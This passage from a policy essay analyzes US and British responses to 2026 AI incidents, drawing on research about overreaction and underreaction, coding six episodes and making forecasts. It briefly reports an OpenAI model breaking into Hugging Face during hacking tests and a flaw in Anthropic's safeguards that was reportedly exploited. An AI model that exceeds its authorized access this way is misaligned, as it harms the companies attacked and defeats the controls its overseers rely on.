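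Britain's AI Security Institute has more money and experience, but companies cooperate with it by choice. Anthropic reportedly skipped the institute's pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1.

The White House also created a task force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to bring together the administration's scattered work on AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October. Curi writes that it has 120 days to do its work, so its deadline would fall between late January and mid-February 2027, depending on when the count began.

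### Talks with China

In September the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could be useful in an incident like the one at Hugging Face. If an American lab's model broke into a Chinese company during a test, officials in Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack, and American officials would need a quick way to explain what happened.

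Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), but he gave no details. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had also agreed that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. Kornbluh quotes Trump as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology. That is hard to reconcile with joint guardrails, and without a text of the agreements it is unclear what either government promised.

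### A day for one product, months for a general rule

In June, the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models the day after Bessent heard about the flaw in the company's safeguards. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in on July 21. A voluntary accord followed 70 days later, and its first deadline falls 163 days after the disclosure.

Schiff asked in September whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel," in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026). The South African computer scientist Benjamin Rosman argued in *AI is advancing faster than our plans to manage its consequences* (Rosman, 2026) that governments dangerously underestimate how soon AI could automate intellectual work. This criticism fits legislatures better than the intelligence agencies, which had warned of powerful AI attacks before the summer's break-ins came to light.

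The administration says it is holding back deliberately. Kupor told Curi that the worst thing officials could do was to regulate based on "a static set of knowledge." The compute thresholds of 2023 support his point, since reasoning models made them a poor guide to ability within two years. He also said that everyone in the administration agreed that "we need to win." In February, at a summit in India, the American delegation had rejected global governance of AI, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). If rules slow American labs but not Chinese ones, the United States could lose its lead without the world becoming safer. That is a reasonable objection to licensing or a long pause, but a weak one to compulsory incident reports, which take little time and which the labs were already partly producing.

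The speeds differed partly because restricting two products takes one decision about one company, while a general rule has to define which models it covers, who tests them and what counts as failure. In July there was also no product to withdraw, because the main model was internal and OpenAI had begun stopping its riskiest work.

A lack of legal power explains less of the government's response than it seems to. Only Congress can create a licensing system, but officials had other powers. In June they used an export law, though they stretched it. In 2023 President Biden had used the Defense Production Act to make companies report their safety tests without waiting for Congress. Trump could have tried the same after July, perhaps adding a duty to report break-ins.

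Competition with China could explain both the haste and the slowness. Officials reportedly suspected that a Chinese-linked group had used the flaw in June, and the same rivalry makes them reluctant to slow American developers. It does less to explain why American customers also went without Fable 5 for 18 days.

The administration is also divided. Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, have encouraged some oversight, according to Curi, while Sacks and the Pentagon's Emil Michael are wary of anything that slows development or protects the biggest companies from competition. One faction can push through a single emergency order in an afternoon, but a general rule needs every faction to agree. Both sides could accept a voluntary accord.

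Companies may also have weakened the rules. In October, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the original FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release harder to prevent than under existing law. The draft was awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for slower development a month earlier. But it appeared after the accord, so it can't explain the slow response in July and August. Industry influence also did not protect Anthropic in June.

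Officials' response to the MONITOR Act may help show which of these explanations is right. Hashim and colleagues say the act would in effect formalize the administration's existing pre-release reviews of models. If officials have mainly been held back by a lack of legal authority, they should welcome it. If they oppose it while continuing the reviews, they probably prefer to keep their discretion.

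## Which features of an institution predict under- or overreaction

The US government restricted Anthropic's models within a day in June 2026, but it still had no binding rule months after July's break-in at Hugging Face. Political scientists and accident researchers have tried for decades to explain such contrasts, mostly with wars, epidemics and budgets in mind. They disagree about the causes, but their theories suggest features an outsider can look for in a government or company before the next surprise.

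### Long neglect, then a burst

Between 1939 and 1950, the US Congress made only two very minor changes to Social Security, the public pension system. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform, commissions recommended it, and members introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. In 1950, Congress raised benefits by 77% and greatly widened coverage. *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions* (Jones, Sulkin and Larsen, 2003) attributes this pattern to friction, the difficulty of turning new information into a decision. This difficulty comes partly from bargaining, partly from research, and partly from people not knowing they have a decision to make.

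They measured how uneven change was in 15 sets of data on budgets, laws, hearings, elections and share prices. Their main statistic was kurtosis,

*k* = *m*₄/*m*₂²,

where *m*₂ is the average squared distance from the mean and *m*₄ is the average of that distance to the fourth power. A normal distribution has a *k* of 3. Suppose an agency's budget stays the same in 98 years out of 100, rises 10% in one and falls 10% in another. Then *m*₂ is 2, *m*₄ is 200 and *k* is 50. Jones and colleagues found higher values in institutions where decisions cost more. Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues (2009), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective*, found that friction also increased at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark.

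For AI, this implies years of hearings and speeches with very little law, then possibly a sweeping statute. The record since 2023 fits the first part well. Jones and colleagues write that in a democracy it is "easier to talk about an issue than to get serious action." The June order fits less well, because the Commerce Department could restrict a product by letter, with far less friction than Congress faces.

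Imitation may explain that burst better. Walgrave and Vliegenthart's *Why are policy agendas punctuated* found that friction and imitation each contributed to sudden shifts of attention in Belgian parliamentary questions and news coverage in the 1990s. In June, at least five companies called senior officials within a day of Amazon's warning, though some may have had their own reasons for calling.

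A burst is not necessarily an overreaction. Truman's reform came suddenly after a decade of delay, but that doesn't make it too large.

### Mistakes and deliberate choices

The political scientist Moshe Maor argues that leaders sometimes choose disproportionate policies on purpose, though most researchers treat such policies as errors. In *Crisis management and disproportionate policy rhetoric and doctrines*, he gives the example of central banks, which lent freely in the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008 because a visibly excessive commitment could stop a panic. Leaders can also choose to do too little. They may say they want to wait for more information, or promise that a policy will not put anyone at a disadvantage.

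Scott Kupor of the White House task force gave a similar reason for holding back in 2026. But under Maor's test, a response is deliberately disproportionate only if researchers can show that leaders themselves saw it as disproportionate, designed it to be so, and debated it carefully. Kupor presumably thinks the administration's restraint is proportionate, so it would not pass. The June order also fails the test and looks much more like haste than design, since officials had about 24 hours. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes tense calls with Dario Amodei and a Friday morning meeting that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent joined remotely on his way to an event in Houston.

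Maor (2019), in *Deliberate disproportionate policy response*, adds that politicians who do too little in order to avoid blame may later overreact on purpose. If he is right, an AI incident that voters can trace to official inaction is more dangerous politically than one nobody could have prevented.

### What makes leaders act on a warning

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl compared successful surprise attacks with cases where intelligence worked, such as the Battle of Midway in 1942. He concluded that defenders need precise intelligence about a particular attack and leaders willing to act on it, more than they need greater imagination.

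Dahl's two conditions help explain whether leaders act, but not whether they choose the right action. In May 2026 an OpenAI team saw a precise sign of trouble, but the company's leaders did not grasp its significance. Amazon's report on Fable 5 was also precise, and Bessent took it seriously, but the response was too large.

A precise warning can also lose detail as people pass it on. *The fallacy of unambiguous warning*, published by the US Army War College, points out that people with different roles handle information before it reaches policymakers, and any of them can misread it. Amazon's finding went from researchers to a chief executive and then to a Treasury secretary. The most important detail, whether weaker models could do the same thing, could easily have been lost.

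Meyer, De Franco and Otto treat warning as a problem of persuasion. In a later essay, *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (2020), Meyer lists what the most effective warners had in common: personal trust from earlier contact, a good record, an understanding of what leaders care about, a similar political outlook, and a willingness to take professional risks. Only the good record has much to do with being right. On this account, a call from a chief executive whom officials know will often achieve more than a careful report from an unfamiliar evaluator.

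Meyer also thinks people blame leaders too readily, because many warnings are vague or offer no practical recommendation. Past false alarms also affect how officials respond. He suggests that European officials underestimated the coronavirus partly because they had planned for influenza and, in Britain, because many remembered being accused of overreacting to swine flu in 2009. Criticism of the June order could have made American officials more hesitant in July, though there is no direct evidence that it did.

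### Organizations that look for small failures

Weick and Sutcliffe, in *Managing the Unexpected*, take their lessons from aircraft carriers, nuclear power plants and firefighting crews, which do dangerous work but rarely fail. These organizations distrust simple explanations, watch daily operations closely, practice recovering from mistakes and encourage people to report errors. In a crisis, they let the person who knows most about the problem decide, whatever their rank.

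A lab that worked this way would investigate a near miss as thoroughly as an accident. Anthropic came close to this standard when it searched its test records after OpenAI's disclosure. OpenAI did the opposite in early July, when it fixed a security problem and let the hacking tests resume.

Weick and Sutcliffe also warn that plans can be harmful, because people try to make the event fit the prepared response. This objection has force against fixed triggers, but less against a plan that offers several responses and states the evidence each one needs. *Revisiting high-reliability organizing* criticizes the high-reliability research for simplifying processes that make its recommendations less effective. The research is also difficult to apply to AI because an aircraft carrier's crew repeats much the same operations thousands of times, while a lab's newest model is always unfamiliar.

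### Causes shared by both kinds of error

Meyer (2016), in *Over- and under-reaction to transboundary threats*, looked for causes that could make an institution either overreact or underreact. He judged responses by the knowledge and means available at the time. His six cases were the September 11 attacks, the invasion of Iraq, the 2008 financial crisis, swine flu, the Icelandic ash cloud of 2010 and Russia's aggression against Ukraine in 2014.

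He found three recurring causes: leaders applied the lessons of a vivid recent crisis to a different kind of threat, left the decision to a body concerned with only one kind of risk, or strongly wanted a particular outcome before they saw the evidence.

The ash cloud shows how the second cause can produce an overreaction. Aviation authorities closed much of northern Europe's airspace under a rule that required aircraft to avoid ash at any concentration. The closure disrupted travel for 10 million passengers and cost the industry more than $1.7 billion. After five days, officials began reopening the airspace, dividing it into three zones by ash concentration.

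In June 2026 American officials similarly first insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, and later accepted a classifier that blocked the known technique almost every time. They were also using an export law, which led them to focus on users' nationality instead of the flaw's severity. Meyer's third cause fits January 2025 best, because the Republicans had promised to repeal Biden's order before they saw o3 or R1.

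### Eight features that outsiders can check

"Mindfulness" and "receptive leadership" are hard to observe from outside, and raters can be tempted to see them only in organizations that did well. The features below are cruder but easier to check. Raters should use only documents and events dated before the decision.

| Feature | Code "yes" if |
|---|---|
| In-house technical testing | The institution's own employees had tested similar models for dangerous abilities in the previous year |
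| Access before release | Those employees or other staff could use the model concerned before the public could |
| Independent warning channel | Someone outside the company that made the model had a standing duty to receive reports of danger, and could stop the model or had to alert someone who could |
| Protection of dissent | A law or contract barred the model's developer from punishing staff who reported a serious danger to the authorities, even if nothing illegal had happened |
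| Actions ranked by severity | A written policy named at least two responses of different force and the evidence needed for each |
| Reversible first step | The institution could cancel its first step within 30 days and leave those affected about where they had started |
| Rivalry | In the previous year, the institution's leaders had publicly named a country or company they wanted to stay ahead of in AI |
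| Personal ties | In the previous 30 days, an AI company's executive had privately discussed the danger with an official who took part in the decision |

Each episode involved several institutions, so the next table codes one decision from each:

- **GPT-3:** the American government's lack of any measure on general-purpose models by the end of 2021.
- **ChatGPT:** OpenAI's decision to open the chatbot to everyone in November 2022.
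- **The 2023 turn:** the British government's summit, announced on June 7, and the testing institute that followed.
- **DeepSeek:** the American government's repeal of its reporting rules in January 2025 without a replacement.
- **June order:** the Commerce Department's restrictions of June 12, 2026.
- **Summer pauses:** OpenAI's first pause, in July 2026.

"No" includes cases where the public record shows nothing.

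| Feature | GPT-3 | ChatGPT | 2023 turn | DeepSeek | June order | Summer pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house testing | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Access before release | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Independent channel | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Protection of dissent | No | No | No | Unclear | Yes, narrowly | Yes, narrowly |
| Ranked actions | No | No | No | No | No | Yes |
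| Reversible first step | No step | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rivalry | Yes | No | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Personal ties | No | Not applicable | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Not applicable |
| Size of response | Too small | Too small | About right or slightly too small | Too small | Too large | Slightly too small |

### Which features sort the cases

Testing and early access do not predict whether an institution will under- or overreact. OpenAI had both before ChatGPT and still took too few precautions, and the American government had both before its overreaction in June. An institution can employ good testers and still make decisions without consulting them. Testing did seem to help in Britain's quick response to Mythos Preview, which is not in the table. British officials based their advice on what their own testers had found.

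Having a ranked list of possible responses comes closest to predicting whether an institution reacted proportionately. OpenAI, the only institution with a written scale, responded almost proportionately in July 2026. But the break-in seems to have caused its pause, not the scale, so the Preparedness Framework deserves only part of the credit. The June case is stronger evidence for ranking responses, because officials had not agreed on any measure between asking Anthropic to act and restricting every foreign user.

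Personal ties between officials and company executives are a better predictor of whether a government acts than of whether it acts well. Rishi Sunak met the heads of three labs two weeks before announcing the Bletchley summit, and Bessent heard from Amazon's chief executive the day before the June order. The American government did nothing about GPT-3, and no executive is known to have pressed it to act. This pattern fits Meyer's account of persuasion, but the evidence for it is only two contacts. It also suggests a danger for policy, because executives will raise a competitor's flaws more readily than their own.

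Whether a first step is reversible helps determine how long an institution's mistake lasts, but doesn't predict the mistake itself. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported the first partial reopening two weeks after the June order. American officials first had to work out what to measure, whereas the aviation authorities had a number to measure and started reopening after five days.

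Rivalry was present both when the American government did too little about GPT-3 and when it did too much in June, so it doesn't predict whether an institution will underreact or overreact. Whether dissent was protected depends mostly on the date, because California's law took effect in January 2026, so the table can't separate the effect of protection from the effects of everything else that had changed by then. No episode had an independent warning channel, so the record can't show whether one would help.

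### How little six cases can prove

With eight features and six cases, a pattern can easily appear by chance. Suppose every entry were the result of a coin toss. A feature would match the single overreaction perfectly, by being present only in June or absent only in June, with probability 2/64, or 1/32. The chance that at least one of eight independent features would do so is

1 − (31/32)⁸ ≈ 22%.

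None of the features managed even that.

Whoever fills in such a table also knows how each episode ended, and may interpret "access" or "ties" more generously where that supports the explanation. Precise definitions reduce this problem, and a second coder who had not seen the last row would reduce it further, though it would be difficult to find a qualified person who doesn't already know how episodes such as ChatGPT's release turned out.

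Changing a single verdict can change the result. If the 2023 turn counts as an overreaction, as many of its critics thought, then personal ties were present in both overreactions and in no clear underreaction, which would make ties look like the best predictor in the table. If instead the June order counts as reasonable on that Friday afternoon, there is no overreaction left to explain.

Experts disagree about older cases too. Meyer classifies the response to swine flu as an overreaction because the WHO was slow to recognize that the virus was no more lethal than ordinary influenza. But the governments that ordered vaccine early could not yet have known how lethal the virus was.

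Meyer's own table is also weak because he searched for causes of which at least two were present in all his cases, so it unsurprisingly shows them. He also left out successes, so the table can't show whether misapplied lessons and narrow agencies are any less common in governments that respond well. The six AI episodes have much the same weakness, since none is a clear success. Meyer reasonably calls his cases pilots and his causes hypotheses.

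### Does neglect now make a harsh reaction more likely?

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, thinks the US government will be unable to withstand public pressure over AI because it has almost no rules for it. In *The Coming AI Backlash*, he predicts that AI policy will be the most important issue in the 2028 presidential election. He cites a poll in which 26% of voters had positive feelings about AI and 46% had negative ones, and he expects lost jobs, dangerous misuse and government surveillance to turn that dislike into political pressure. State lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and two prominent members of Congress have called for a national halt to data center construction.

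McGuire also considers a "draconian pause" politically unsustainable. He wants the government to limit AI surveillance of citizens, spread AI's economic gains, and test advanced models before deployment, as it does with drugs. He expects substantial rules and thinks officials can still choose whether to design them calmly.

Research on friction partly supports McGuire, since long inaction can end in a large change. Maor supplies a motive, because politicians whom voters blame for inaction may want to look as tough as possible. McGuire's argument is weakest in assuming that voters will care enough. He notes that AI did not appear in Gallup's list of the country's most important problems. Unemployment was still low in late 2026, and extinction warnings have not led to sustained public action, as people can dislike something for years without voting on it.

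A single disaster could change that faster than a gradual loss of jobs would. Moderate rules might then protect the industry, because officials could tighten an existing standard instead of inventing a ban. But an existing regulator could also make it easier for angry politicians to impose harsh restrictions. We can't tell from the American record which is more likely, because no administration has yet tried moderate binding rules for long enough.

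### Predictions for one future event

A table made after the fact is easy to adjust, so a future event is a fairer test. The event here is the first statement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, in its own publication or a securities filing, that AI did more than half of the company's research without human help for at least a month. The statement must cover all the company's research, measured by the hours that skilled people would have needed. If none of the three has made such a statement by the end of 2028, the predictions lapse.

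The probabilities are rough judgments. They assume that the institutions keep the features they had in early December 2026.

| Prediction | Time limit | Probability | Feature or theory tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| The United States adopts no new binding federal rule that covers every lab automating its research | 90 days | 90% | Friction |
| The American government issues no binding order restricting the announcing lab or its models | 30 days | 85% | General news moves officials less than a specific warning |
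| Britain's institute publishes a technical assessment of the lab's models before any EU body does | 60 days | 65% | In-house testing |
| The lab does not stop all training of its most capable models for two weeks or more | 60 days | 80% | Rivalry |
| If the lab's written policy requires safeguards at this level, it publicly states that they are in place | 30 days | 75% | Ranked actions |

The standard score for such forecasts is the squared difference between each probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.25. If all five predictions apply and the probabilities are right, the expected average is about 0.16. If the American government adopts a general rule and also restricts the lab, while the other three predictions come true, the average is about 0.35, which would be worse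 than guessing and good evidence against the account of the American government given here.

The forecast depends partly on personal ties. If, within the first two weeks, an executive at another company privately brings a cabinet member evidence of a specific danger in the lab's models, the chance of a restrictive order within 30 days rises from 15% to perhaps 50%. If officials issue one, there is an 80% chance they lift or substantially narrow it within 60 days.

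McGuire's argument will take longer to test. If Congress has passed no binding law on frontier AI before the announcement, there is perhaps a 30% chance that it will give the government power to halt training within the following two years. If Congress has already required testing and incident reports, 15% seems more reasonable. Only one of these conditions can hold for the United States, so a proper test would also need data from other countries, or from American states that regulated at different times.
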